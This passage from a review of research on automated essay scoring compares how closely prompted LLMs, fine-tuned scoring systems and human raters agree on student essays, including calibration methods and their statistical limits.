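The most extensive evidence for replacing a human rater comes from *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, November 2026). They used 631 German-language responses from an earlier assessment of how students reason with information they find online. In the economics tasks, students argued about questions such as whether to use personalised nudges to save energy. In the medical tasks, they diagnosed cases such as breathing problems during a climb of Mount Everest. Responses were limited to 250 or 300 words, which is short for an essay. Two to five trained raters scored each response.

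The rubrics divide the scoring into many small judgements, most of them yes or no, such as whether the student named the most likely diagnosis. The models scored 95 of the 103 criteria. The other eight are overall scores, one per task, which the researchers calculated from the rest. Because of data protection, they used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. They tried 15 of these with many prompts. Some prompts contained little more than the task and the rubric, some added a transcript of the raters' training meeting, and some took the model through the criteria one by one. Counting each task separately, they tested 523 configurations, or combinations of model and prompt.

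For each criterion, Baumartz and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha among the human raters. Like kappa, alpha measures agreement and corrects for chance agreement, but it allows more than two raters and missing scores. They then replaced one rater with a model and calculated alpha again. On 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one configuration could replace at least one rater without lowering alpha. On 90, at least one passed the alternative annotator test (ε = 0.15).

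Many of the improvements were large, with the best replacement raising alpha by at least 0.10 on 64 of the 91 criteria in the detailed results. In the Everest task, the three human raters had an alpha of 0.614 on whether the student had named the most likely diagnosis. Replacing one of them with Llama 3.3, a 2024 model from Meta, raised it to 0.912, and four configurations reached that figure. An alpha that high requires the model and the two remaining raters to agree on nearly every response. None of these models had been trained on human-scored answers from the assessment, and all were weaker than the best commercial models of late 2026.

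The same example shows a limit of the method, which counts a criterion as a success if a model can replace any one rater, including the least consistent. Agreement rose so much partly because the rater who was replaced had often disagreed with the other two. On whether students had reached a clear conclusion in the nudging task, human alpha was 0.035, barely above chance, and the researchers traced this largely to one person. The best replacement raised alpha to 0.471. This is good evidence that the programme had a problem with one rater, but weaker evidence that the model could replace a good rater.

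The human raters often agreed poorly, with only 5 of the 31 economics criteria and 32 of the 72 medical ones reaching a level that the researchers call at least tentatively acceptable. On one medical criterion, alpha rose from 0.119 to 0.156, which counts as a success although the panel still hardly agreed. At the other extreme, some failures are weak evidence against the models. On one criterion, all the human raters gave every response the same answer, so alpha was 1. When scores vary so little, a few different answers from a model are enough to lower alpha to about 0.

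Half of the twelve failures were on the question of whether the student had seriously attempted the task. Human raters answered yes about 94% of the time. In seven of the eight tasks, the models answered yes for every response, much like Rater C in the earlier example, who gave every essay a 4. In the wind park task, alpha on this question fell from 0.844 to at most 0.396.

When Baumartz and colleagues replaced two raters at once, the number of successful criteria rose slightly, to 93. This increase is not stronger evidence for the models, because they tended to agree with each other more than the human raters did. Adding a second model can therefore raise the panel's agreement without bringing either model closer to the remaining humans.

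### Mathematics answers and essays in a state test

The highest agreement in this group of studies, a QWK of 0.951, comes from mathematics. Tian and colleagues, of the University of Washington and the company Colleague AI, used 822 student responses from the Massachusetts state tests. Trained raters had already given each response an official score. The researchers gave the models much of what a human rater would have: the full question, the official rubric, and sample responses at different score levels, which served as an answer key. These materials were the same for every response to a given question.

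Researchers tested four models released in 2025. English responses have two scores, one for reading comprehension and analysis and one for written expression and conventions. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between the models' scores and the official scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | English: comprehension and analysis | English: expression and conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
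| GPT-5 | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.785 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.874 | not calculated | 0.564 | 0.393 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.808 | 0.818 | 0.890 | 0.755 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.778 |

In mathematics, GPT-5 gave the exact official score 83.9% of the time. The state reports correlations of 0.95 to 0.97 between its human raters. QWK cannot exceed the correlation, so GPT-5's correlation with the official scores was also at least 0.95. On these answers, GPT-5 agreed with a human rater about as closely as another human would, although the state's figures come from different responses.

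The mathematics result looks somewhat better than it would in ordinary marking because there were only about five responses per question and, judging from the reported errors, the scores were spread almost evenly from 0 to 4. Real scores usually cluster more. If the variance in this data were 1 instead of nearly 2, the same errors would give a QWK of about 0.91, which is still high. The paper's discussion section gives the mathematics QWK as 0.834 instead of 0.951, without explaining the difference. The reported error sizes fit 0.951 much better.

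Missing scores are a more serious obstacle to replacing human raters. GPT-5 returned usable scores for 273 of the 332 mathematics responses, but only 128 of the 228 English responses. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest QWK for comprehension and analysis, scored 113 of the 228. Tian and colleagues suggest timeouts and badly formatted output as likely causes. They warn that models may fail most often on long or complex responses, which would make the results on the rest too favourable.

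The English results also depend heavily on the model and the trait being scored. GPT-5 was the best of the four models in mathematics, but well behind both Claude models on expression and conventions in essays. Tian and colleagues conclude that none of these systems is reliable enough to give final grades alone. They recommend using the systems for feedback during a course, with teachers deciding the official scores.

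### Essays by school pupils, language learners and graduate students

The first studies of ChatGPT found a clear gap between models and human raters on whole essays. In *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?*, Tate and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to score 1,786 essays by American secondary pupils, in three sets. They gave it a short prompt that described top-scoring work but included no scored examples, as a busy teacher might. They reported that its average scores did not differ significantly from the human averages, but its scores for individual essays often differed from the human scores. Weighted kappa between model and human (with different weights from QWK) was 0.52, 0.23 and 0.52 on the three sets, compared with 0.79 between two human raters on the first set. The researchers thought the model might be good enough for low-stakes practice.

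GPT-4o, a later model, did better on essays in Turkish. For *Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence*, Aydın, Kışla and colleagues (2025) collected 590 complaint emails about a tour, which learners of Turkish wrote in 20 minutes. GPT-4o scored them out of 10 using a rubric with six criteria and no examples. Its QWK with the human scores was 0.72, and its average score was 6.2, compared with 6.1 for the raters. However, the model's and raters' scores differed by more than 2.5 points on 15% of the essays.

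Only one of the 20 raters scored each essay, so nobody knows how well two of them would have agreed. Some raters consistently scored further above or below GPT-4o than others, and these differences made up about a third of the variation in the gap between model and human scores. If they came entirely from the raters' severity, and not from the essays each received, removing them would raise QWK to about 0.79, which is a hint in the model's favour. Aydın and colleagues still recommend the model as an addition to human raters, not a substitute, and caution teachers against treating such tools as ready for classroom use.

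The most direct comparison with human raters on long texts was unfavorable to the models. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) used 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language. The reviews averaged 1,321 words, and two or three experts had scored almost all of them from 1 to 10 on nine criteria. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 for the nine scores in three ways: all at once, one after another in the same conversation, and in nine separate prompts.

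Two human experts almost always agreed with each other more than an expert agreed with a model. The models agreed with each other even more closely than the experts did, so agreement among models is not evidence that they score like people. Separate prompts helped a little. Each model's best rate of adjacent agreement with an expert was between 59% and 88%, but this measure is lenient here because both human and model scores clustered around their averages. Wang and colleagues call the models' assessments "reasonably good" and say they do not advocate replacing humans.

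### Choosing the best of many configurations

The main objection to the German results is that the researchers tried many configurations and counted a criterion as a success if any one of them worked. Part of the best result is therefore likely to be luck, as in studies that report only their best prompt.

With this many attempts, luck can make a loss of agreement look like a gain. Suppose that 50 configurations all truly lower alpha by 0.10, and that chance typically moves each result up or down by 0.08. If these errors were independent, the best of the 50 would appear to raise alpha by about 0.08. The inflation is smaller when all the configurations score the same responses, as they did here. But one task had only 48 responses, and in most tasks Baumartz and colleagues tried about 50 configurations, each in place of every human rater in turn, which gave them well over 100 chances of success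 on a typical criterion.

Their full results look very different from the headline figures. Only 14.6% of the 20,464 replacements they tried kept or raised agreement. The alternative annotator test was more lenient, and 42% of 5,787 combinations of configuration and criterion passed it. The test's fifth step corrects for the multiple comparisons with human raters, but not for the number of configurations tried. The two methods often favoured different configurations. In seven of the eight tasks, the ten best by alpha and the ten best by the annotator test overlapped by 21% on average, and in the eighth they did not overlap.

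Luck is unlikely to explain all 91 successes. Several configurations often did equally well, and gains of 0.20 or 0.30 are large for sampling error alone. But finding out how many of the successes would hold up requires testing on new responses, and Baumartz and colleagues report no such test. They did have some of the models score the same responses five times and found the scores mostly consistent, but this measures variation between runs, not luck in the sample.

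They acknowledge this limit, calling their findings "best-case results". They say that most configurations lowered agreement, that humans must still validate a model for each task and criterion, and that models cannot replace all the raters. They also do not claim that the models' scores are correct. The human raters are the only reference, so a model that scored more accurately than the humans could lower agreement and count as a failure.

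The other studies involved much less selection. Aydın and colleagues used one model and one prompt, so their QWK of 0.72 is not the best of many attempts. They also reported 0.76 after removing essays on which the model and the rater differed by four points or more, but removing the worst errors would improve any rater's figures. Tate and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because teachers could use it free of charge, not because it scored best. Wang and colleagues published results for all three models and all three ways of asking. Tian and colleagues ran one procedure with four models and reported results for all four, although the missing responses are also a form of selection.

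None of these four studies found that a model could replace a human rater across whole essays. Two lacked a second human score for the same texts or relied on published figures for human agreement, and three used models from 2024 or earlier. A stronger test would use a current model with a prompt fixed in advance, and compare its scores with those of at least three trained raters on essays that were not used to choose the prompt.

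## The view that general-purpose models fall short of human raters and trained scoring systems

A testing programme that wants to use fewer human raters can prompt a general-purpose LLM or, as Texas does, train a scoring system on its own marked essays. Many researchers believe that a general-purpose LLM, given instructions and at most a few examples, scores less accurately than either human raters or a trained system. To test both comparisons, a study needs a second human score and a trained system's results on the same essays, and few studies have both.

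### The first results, 2023 and 2024

Mizumoto and Eguchi (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of Using an AI Language Model for Automated Essay Scoring*, ran one of the first large tests. They had text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, score all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11. Its scores matched the human ones on 54% of the essays and came within one level on 89%, a lenient standard when the human scores have only three levels. When they combined its scores with measures of vocabulary, syntax and cohesion in a regression, QWK reached 0.61. They concluded that GPT could usefully support human raters. But the regression was fitted to human scores, which makes it a small trained system, so 0.61 is not what GPT-3 achieved alone. They also did not compare their results with those of existing scoring systems.

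*Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4* (Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with both human raters and a trained scoring system. The researchers worked for Duolingo, and the essays came from its online English test, which gave test takers five minutes for each one. Two trained raters assigned each essay to one of the six language levels of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), from A1 to C2, or to one of two categories for unscorable responses. The two raters' quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, was 0.87. Duolingo's own scoring system, which combines 85 linguistic features and was trained on hundreds of thousands of responses, reached 0.84 with the first rater.

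Without scored examples, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 did better than a classifier that used only the number of characters in the response. Both models put most essays in the two middle levels. With one example for each of the eight categories, GPT-4 began to use the whole scale and its QWK rose to 0.81. Further examples brought no significant gain. GPT-3.5 needed two examples per category to beat the length classifier. The human rater did best, followed by the trained system and then GPT-4, as sceptics would expect, but the gap between first and last was only 0.06 QWK.

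Mansour, Albatarni and colleagues (2024) found a far wider gap in *Can Large Language Models Automatically Score Proficiency of Written Essays?*, which had GPT-3.5 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 score the whole of ASAP. They wrote four prompts of increasing detail. The simplest had no rubric, and the two most detailed had a rubric and one scored example. They tried all four on one task of each type and used the best prompt for the other tasks of that type. They compared the results with published QWK values for two systems that other researchers had trained, one on essays from the same task and the other only on essays from different ASAP tasks.

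| ASAP task | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | Trained on the same task | Trained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (persuasive) | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.856 | 0.701 |
| 2 (persuasive) | 0.193 | 0.562 | 0.750 | 0.662 |
| 3 (source-based) | 0.198 | −0.059 | 0.756 | 0.722 |
| 4 (source-based) | 0.416 | 0.201 | 0.851 | 0.686 |
| 5 (source-based) | 0.576 | 0.418 | 0.847 | 0.697 |
| 6 (source-based) | 0.606 | 0.363 | 0.858 | 0.705 |
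| 7 (narrative) | 0.123 | 0.359 | 0.838 | 0.700 |
| 8 (narrative) | 0.276 | 0.201 | 0.779 | 0.685 |
| Average | 0.313 | 0.297 | 0.817 | 0.695 |

The average QWK between two human raters was 0.75 on these tasks. GPT-3.5 came closest to this on tasks 5 and 6, where students wrote short answers about a text. Llama 2 was very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On task 5 its QWK was 0.05 without the rubric and 0.35 with it, while on task 1 the rubric lowered it from 0.33 to 0.09. Mansour and colleagues used one randomly chosen example, partly to keep the prompts within the models' length limits, and acknowledge that more examples might have helped.

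### Later models and the essays they misjudge

Kundu and Barbosa, of the University of Alberta, also reported weak agreement on ASAP in 2024. They and two colleagues tested newer models in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher et al., 2026). The paper compared three GPT and three Llama models, used as a teacher would find them, with a rubric but no training. The essays came from two ASAP tasks and from DREsS, a collection by undergraduates learning English as a foreign language. The table gives the QWK with the human score, followed by Pearson's r in brackets. For ASAP, the human score is the first rater's.

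| Second rater or model | ASAP task 1 | ASAP task 7 | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.72 (0.72) | 0.72 (0.72) | no second rating |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.28 (0.54) | 0.17 (0.40) | 0.12 (0.45) |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 (0.57) | 0.19 (0.49) | 0.19 (0.32) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.15 (0.47) | 0.14 (0.42) | 0.34 (0.46) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 (0.12) | 0.04 (0.22) | 0.20 (0.34) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.21 (0.42) | 0.15 (0.39) | 0.32 (0.41) |
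| GPT-5 mini | 0.14 (0.34) | 0.16 (0.31) | 0.19 (0.36) |

On task 1, which has a six-point scale, GPT-5 mini's scores were on average 1.2 points away from the first human rater's, while the second human rater's were about a third of a point away. Including two scored examples in the prompt helped a little for some models and datasets, but not all.

The correlations are much higher than the QWK values, so a large part of the disagreement is in the level and spread of the scores. Rescaling could correct some of it, but would not bring the models up to human agreement, because it cannot raise QWK above r. The best r on the ASAP tasks is 0.57, against 0.72 for a second human, so these models also ranked the essays less accurately than a person did.

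Mathew and colleagues read the essays on which the models and the human raters differed most. The models scored short, thinly argued essays higher than the humans did when the essays were readable and on topic. Their feedback often noted that the essay had addressed the question, even where the argument was weak. They scored long, well-developed essays with small mistakes lower than the humans did. A grammar checker found at least one error, most often in spelling, in every essay that human raters had given the top score. The raters had evidently overlooked these errors, while the models often mentioned them and took marks off. Human scores also rose steeply with length but hardly changed with readability. Mathew and colleagues suspect that people forgive small errors when the content is good, but say that existing datasets cannot show whether this is true.

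Some of this pattern would appear with any second rater. A rater's lowest-scored essays include some that the rater judged too harshly, and another rater will tend to score those higher. If two human raters' scores correlate at 0.72 and have the same spread, essays that the first rater scores 2 points below the mean will, on average, be only 1.44 points below the mean in the second rater's scores. A model should be faulted only for compressing scores toward the mean by more than a second human rater would.

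*Comparing English Essay Scoring*, presented at a conference in April 2026, also found problems at the ends of the scale. It covers 1,244 essays by learners of English, drawn from a Cambridge collection. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the human scores, and the ICC between raters was 0.54. A Bland-Altman analysis, which plots the difference between two raters' scores against their average, showed the clearest discrepancies for very low and very high scores. However, the correlation is within the range of 0.50 to 0.60 that Ellis Page gave as typical of two human judges, so it is not obviously worse than human performance. Whether GPT-4o fell short on these essays depends on how well two Cambridge examiners would have agreed about them.

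The evidence from university coursework is more troubling. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cardiff, Sheffield Hallam and Melbourne universities, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant on 50 essays of about 1,500 words by first-year bioscience students in Britain. An academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, and the researchers combined these marks into an overall mark out of 100. The models marked the same essays under four conditions. In the first, the model had only the rubric and the essay. In the second, it marked all the essays in one chat. In the other two, the researchers also gave it human marks, either alone or with the markers' feedback.

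The models' average marks looked plausible, ranging from 3.6 below the human mean of 66.1 to 7.3 above it. On single essays, however, their overall marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it, and their marks for organisation differed from the human ones by as much as 40. Adding human marks and feedback improved the results only slightly and unevenly. Randomness was not the main cause of the differences. When the models marked 15 of the essays five times each, the ICC for the overall mark was 0.97 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for GPT-5.1 Instant.

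Kay and colleagues also estimated that a model would give about 66 to an essay that a person had given 50, and about 67 to an essay that a person had given 80. They write that LLMs may "broadly recognise better and weaker essays", but a difference of one mark is weak support for that claim.

Only one academic marked each essay, so the study has no figure for agreement between human markers. The researchers chose essays to cover a wide range of marks, and some of the extreme marks were probably due to an unusually strict or generous marker. A second academic would also have marked those essays closer to the middle. But this can explain only part of the result, because a second academic who spread marks as widely as the first would reduce a 30-mark difference to one mark only if their judgements were almost unrelated.

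In Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, Kay said that generative AI could not reliably match human marks "even with extensive training of the LLM". This training was information typed into a chat. The researchers did not fine-tune either model, so their results show the limits of prompting but don't show how well a trained system would have done.

### Trained systems on ASAP 2.0

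The main recent evidence on trained systems comes from *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025), by Ormerod and Kehat of Cambium Assessment, the company behind the Texas scoring engine. They fine-tuned six language models on 17,307 essays from ASAP 2.0 and tested them on another 7,421. The models' agreement with the official scores, measured by QWK, was between 0.784 and 0.798, compared with 0.745 between human raters.

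Five of the six are small models with 110 to 183 million parameters. The sixth, a generative Llama model with 8 billion, reached 0.792, almost the same as the best of the small ones. Hardy's meta-analysis of short answers could not separate the effects of a model's architecture and its training. In Ormerod and Kehat's results, architecture made hardly any difference once all the models were trained on scored essays, which suggests that generative models score poorly from a prompt mainly because they lack that training.

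The trained systems agreed with the official scores better than one human rater agreed with another, but they were not necessarily better raters than people. An official score that combines two ratings is easier to agree with than a single rating. Suppose the official score is the average of two ratings that correlate at ρ. A third human rater of the same quality would then have a correlation with that average of

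$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}}$$

With ρ at 0.745, this comes to 0.80. If ASAP 2.0's official scores combine ratings in roughly this way, the trained systems did about as well as another trained human rater would have.

They also did less well on essays by younger pupils. For tenth-graders, who wrote 80% of the test essays, QWK was about 0.80 to 0.81. For sixth- and eighth-graders it was between 0.64 and 0.70. The training set had 9,563 essays by tenth-graders but only 2,094 by sixth-graders and 1,648 by eighth-graders, so the systems may have had too few examples to learn from. Younger pupils' essays may also have varied less in quality, which would lower QWK too. Ormerod and Kehat give human agreement only for the whole dataset, so their figures do not show which explanation is right.

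They did not test any model from a prompt alone, and Mathew and colleagues used the original ASAP, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. *A Comparative Study of the Human, Automated Scoring Model, and GPT-4 Ratings* (2026) provides a more direct test, using 1,908 responses from TOEFL Junior, an ETS test for young learners of English. The researchers prompted GPT-4 in two ways and compared its scores with those of human raters and the test's own trained system. GPT-4's performance was inconsistent across measures of agreement, writing tasks and versions of the test.

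### What a system learns from local scores

Human-scored essays contain information that the rubric lacks, such as how often raters give each score. According to *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches*, 6,280 of the 17,307 training essays in ASAP 2.0 have a score of 3, and only 156, fewer than 1%, have a 6. A system trained on these essays learns that a 6 is rare, while an LLM given only the rubric has to guess how rare it is. Learning this distribution corrects the average and spread of the system's scores, which raises QWK.

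A trained system can also estimate from thousands of human scores how raters weigh one quality against another. A rubric may mention both development and spelling without specifying how many marks a well-argued essay should lose for a few misspelt words. In the study by Mathew and colleagues, prompted models marked down strong essays for small errors, and in these cases they seem to have weighed such qualities differently from the raters.

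Much of what a trained system learns carries over to new essay questions. In the comparison by Mansour and colleagues, the system trained on other tasks had an average QWK of 0.695, which is 0.12 below the system trained on the same task but 0.38 above GPT-3.5. The systems come from different papers, so these differences are rough, but they suggest that most of the same-task system's advantage over GPT-3.5 came from learning how ASAP's raters score in general, and less from seeing answers to the particular question.

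But some of the trained systems' advantage has little to do with judging writing. In the four ASAP sets that use the higher of two ratings as the official score, a trained system can learn to give higher scores. Ormerod and Kehat stopped training their smaller models at the point where QWK was highest on a separate set of essays, which tuned the models to the same measure later used to judge them. A prompted model usually gets no such tuning. One of their systems, DeBERTa, reached a QWK of 0.790 even though it can read only the first 512 tokens of an essay. Ormerod and Kehat find it hard to argue that such a system captures organisation when it never processes the end of a long essay. Higher agreement with the official scores is therefore weak evidence that a trained system applies more of the rubric than a prompted model does.

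### The cost of training data and the age of the models

The usual reply is that trained systems need far more scored essays than most users have. The ASAP tasks have between 723 and 1,805 essays each, and Duolingo's system learned from hundreds of thousands. Training also often has to be repeated for a new question. *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025) uses a trained BERT as the upper limit for judging prompted models, but BERT had to be fine-tuned for the study because a ready-made version existed for only one of the eight ASAP tasks. A teacher who sets a new question for 30 students cannot train a system this way, so the better performance of trained systems is irrelevant to that teacher. A state testing agency is better placed to train one, since it already pays people to score thousands of answers to the same question.

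With a few examples, a general-purpose model can sometimes come close to a system trained on a large set of essays. Yancey and colleagues gave GPT-4 eight examples, which brought it to within 0.03 of Duolingo's system. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) reports a similar success on two ASAP tasks, using a method designed for scoring admissions interviews. In this method, several prompted LLMs divide the work and get a few scored examples. Without any fine-tuning, it reached an average QWK of 0.638 on task 7 and 0.663 on task 8, compared with 0.749 and 0.658 for a leading fine-tuned model. The researchers call the task 7 result competitive, which is generous given the gap of 0.11.

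Simpler methods have also produced good results on ASAP. The Learning Agency's *Assessing ChatGPT Writing Evaluation Skills Using Benchmark Data* reports QWK values of 0.67 to 0.84 between ChatGPT and human raters on overall scores. These are close to the figures for trained systems and far above the 0.01 to 0.30 that Mathew and colleagues found on task 1. Because the results differ so much on the same public dataset, neither study shows how prompted models in general perform on ASAP. The Learning Agency also found that ChatGPT's disagreements with human raters followed a different pattern from human raters' disagreements with each other. A model can therefore match the overall level of agreement between human raters and still make errors that a second human rater would not.

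Most of the models in these studies are also out of date. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are now only of historical interest, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The model that Mathew and colleagues label GPT-5 is actually GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version. Their results did not improve consistently from one generation to the next, which is a reason not to assume that newer models will score essays better, though six models from two families are too few to settle this. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) tests much more recent models on ASAP 2.0 and finds more fault with their use of the scale than with their ranking of the essays.

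The trained systems are old as well. Longformer, the best of Ormerod and Kehat's six, dates from 2020, and their generative model is small by the standards of 2026. Newer models could improve both prompted scoring and trained systems, but trained systems may have less room for improvement. Once a system matches the official scores as closely as another human rater would, chance error in those scores leaves little room for a closer match.

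## The view that models rank essays well but use the score scale wrongly

Some researchers think that LLMs in general judge writing better than their agreement with human scores suggests, and that their main problem is how they use the score scale. A model might rank essays in much the same order as human raters do but give nearly all of them a 3 or a 4. A school could correct much of this by calibrating the model's scores with a few dozen human-scored essays.

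Kai Rangel and Eduardo Davalos, of Trinity University in Texas, argued for this view in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* in November 2026. They had 18 open-weight models score a random sample of 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, which human raters had already scored from 1 to 6. Every model got the same prompt, which included the official rubric but no scored examples. They also tested four of Anthropic's Claude models, but only on the first 50 essays.

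The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached a QWK of 0.604, compared with 0.745 between human raters on this dataset. The median across models was 0.481 and the lowest score was 0.268. Model size made little difference. Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, reached 0.578, statistically indistinguishable from the score of GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion.

Claude Fable 5.1 did much better, at 0.748, but it was tested on only 50 essays, and the 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85. MiniMax-M2.7, an open-weight model, reached 0.610 on the same essays, which is within that interval. The result is too imprecise to show that Fable 5.1 matches a human rater, but it is a good reason not to treat 0.604 as the limit for current models. The error analysis below covers only the open-weight models.

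### Compressed scores and essay length

Human raters gave 85% of the essays a 2, 3 or 4, and the models used those three scores 97% of the time. The standard deviation of the median model's scores was 0.62 times that of the human scores. Essays that human raters scored 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays they scored 1 got 2.15. A second human rater would not normally use so much less of the scale.

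Kimi-K2.6 compressed its scores like the others, even though its average bias was only −0.01. Compression also occurs outside ASAP 2.0. *MAGIC* (2025) reports that an earlier Gemma model's scores on GRE essays stayed close to the mean, while human raters used the full range. Severity, however, varied between models. One scored about half a point too low on average and another about a quarter of a point too high, so findings that LLMs are harsh or lenient apply to particular models, not to LLMs in general.

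Rangel and Davalos also found that the models' scores depended far less on essay length than the human scores did. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.73 for the human raters and 0.42 for the median model. In the shortest fifth of the essays, up to 234 words, the median model scored 0.52 points higher than the humans. In the longest fifth, from 478 words, it scored 0.78 points lower. Compression accounts for some of these gaps, because long essays mostly had high human scores. But compressing scores does not change their order, apart from creating ties, so it cannot explain most of the difference between the two correlations.

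The models made many of their worst errors on the same essays. On 36 of the 1,000 essays, at least two-thirds of the models were two or more points away from the human score. The 24 essays they scored too low had a median length of 674 words, and the 12 they scored too high had a median of 236. Combining models therefore does little by itself. The median of the three best models' scores had a QWK of 0.594, slightly below that of GLM-5.2 alone.

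### How good the ranking is

"Close in order" overstates how well the models ranked the essays. The median model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the human scores, compared with 0.73 for essay length, so sorting the essays by word count would have matched the human order better than the typical model did.

The formula for QWK shows roughly how much of the shortfall comes from compression. If a model has the same average as the human raters and its scores have k times their standard deviation, the formula reduces to

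$$\text{QWK} = r \cdot \frac{2k}{1+k^2}$$

With k at 0.62, the fraction is 0.90, so compression lowers the model's QWK by only a tenth. Using the rank correlation of 0.53 in place of r gives a QWK of 0.47, close to the actual median of 0.48. Correcting the spread perfectly would raise it to about 0.53, still far below the 0.745 between human raters. Most of the gap between the typical model in this study and human raters therefore comes from how the model ranks essays. The view that models rank well but misuse the scale fits the ASAP results of Mathew and colleagues better, because their models' correlations with the human scores were much higher than their QWK values.

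With essay length held constant, the correlation between model and human scores was still positive for all 18 models, with a median of 0.36. Because the model scores contain information that length does not, combining them with length can predict human scores better than using either alone.

### Calibration with 100 scored essays

Rangel and Davalos calibrated the scores as follows:

1. Set aside a small random group of human-scored essays, such as 100, and use only these for the fitting.
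2. Choose the three models that agree best with the human scores on this group, and average their scores for each essay.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the human score from this average and the logarithm of the essay's word count. Because of the logarithm, 100 extra words count for more in a short essay than in a long one.
4. Divide the regression's output into six bands with five cut-points. At first, place them so that each band holds the same share of essays as the human raters gave that score. Then move them one at a time to raise QWK.
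5. Apply the regression and the cut-points to all the other essays.

In one run with 100 essays, the regression was

$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,\bar{m} + 1.39\,\ln(\text{words})$$

where m̄ is the average of the three models' scores. The cut-points were 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. One essay had 610 words, and all three models gave it a 3. The models contribute 0.57 × 3, or 1.71, and the length contributes 1.39 × 6.41, or 8.91. Subtracting 6.91 leaves 3.71. (The paper has 3.68, presumably from unrounded coefficients.) This is above the third cut-point and below the fourth, so the essay gets a 4. The human score was 5, so calibration removed one point of a two-point error.

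The researchers repeated the procedure on 40 random splits for each calibration group size. The table gives the average QWK on the essays they had not used for fitting.

| Method | 25 scored essays | 100 scored essays | 400 scored essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncalibrated | 0.540 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.601 |
| Three models with cut-points | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
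| Length alone with cut-points | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Three models and length | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 |

The uncalibrated figures vary because the calibration essays are also used to choose the best model, and when there are few essays, the choice is sometimes wrong.

With 100 scored essays, the full method agreed with human raters slightly more than they agreed with each other. Its agreement was not far below the 0.78 to 0.80 of Ormerod and Kehat's trained systems, although the test essays were different. It also used the scale much better, giving a 5 or 6 to 71% of the essays that human raters had scored that high, compared with 9% for the best uncalibrated model. Errors of two or more points fell from about 7% of essays to 3%.

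Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration, not the capacity of the models, limits LLM scoring, but their table supports a narrower claim. Cut-points correct how a model uses the scale. With fewer than 400 scored essays, they made the best single model worse, partly because whole-number scores leave few places to draw a boundary. Averaging three models and adding cut-points raised QWK from 0.575 to 0.621. Adding essay length, which changes the order of the essays as well as correcting the scale, raised it by a further 0.137, about three-quarters of the total gain.

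Relying on length would also give pupils who knew about it a reason to pad their essays, and length would then become a poorer guide to quality. In the regression above, doubling an essay's length adds 0.96 to the result, while an extra point from all three models adds only 0.57. The pupil with the 610-word essay could get a 5 by stretching it to 800 words, provided the models still gave it a 3. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length as a scoring feature for consequential decisions and recommend reporting the length-only result as a check on how much a model adds. Without length, though, their best result with 100 scored essays is 0.621, below the usual minimum of 0.70.

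Vaughn and Justice's calculation showed that stretching compressed scores has a drawback even when length plays no part. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) adjusted Claude's marks to match the average and spread of those given by human markers at three British universities. This raised QWK from 0.393 to 0.491, but it also raised the average error from 7.39 to 7.58 marks out of 100.

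Teachers often set new questions, so it matters whether a calibration works on a question it was not fitted to. Rangel and Davalos fitted the method on six of the seven essay prompts in their sample and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each prompt. QWK averaged 0.74 and was at least 0.70 on five of the seven. On one of the other two, a prompt on car-free cities that had the longest essays, the full method reached only 0.63, below the 0.70 of the best uncalibrated model, because the relation between length and score was different.

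These calibrations used about 720 to 820 scored essays from the other prompts, so they do not show that 100 would be enough for a new question. All seven prompts also came from the same collection and shared a rubric.

### Asking which essay is better

The other way to avoid the problem is to have the model compare essays instead of scoring them. In comparative judgement, a judge decides which of two pieces of writing is better, and a statistical procedure turns many such decisions into a scale. The judge doesn't need to know what standard each score represents. The American psychometrician Louis Thurstone developed the theory in the 1920s for human judges.

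Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, applied the idea to LLM essay scoring. They gave the model the essay question, the rubric and two essays, and asked it to explain its reasoning and then name the better essay or declare a tie. Because the order of the essays can affect a model's choice, they presented each pair in both orders and counted contradictory answers as a tie. They used a random sample of 5,000 pairs, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of essays.

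They then looked for a number for each essay that would best explain these decisions. If essays i and j have the values s<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>j</sub>, the probability that i wins is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

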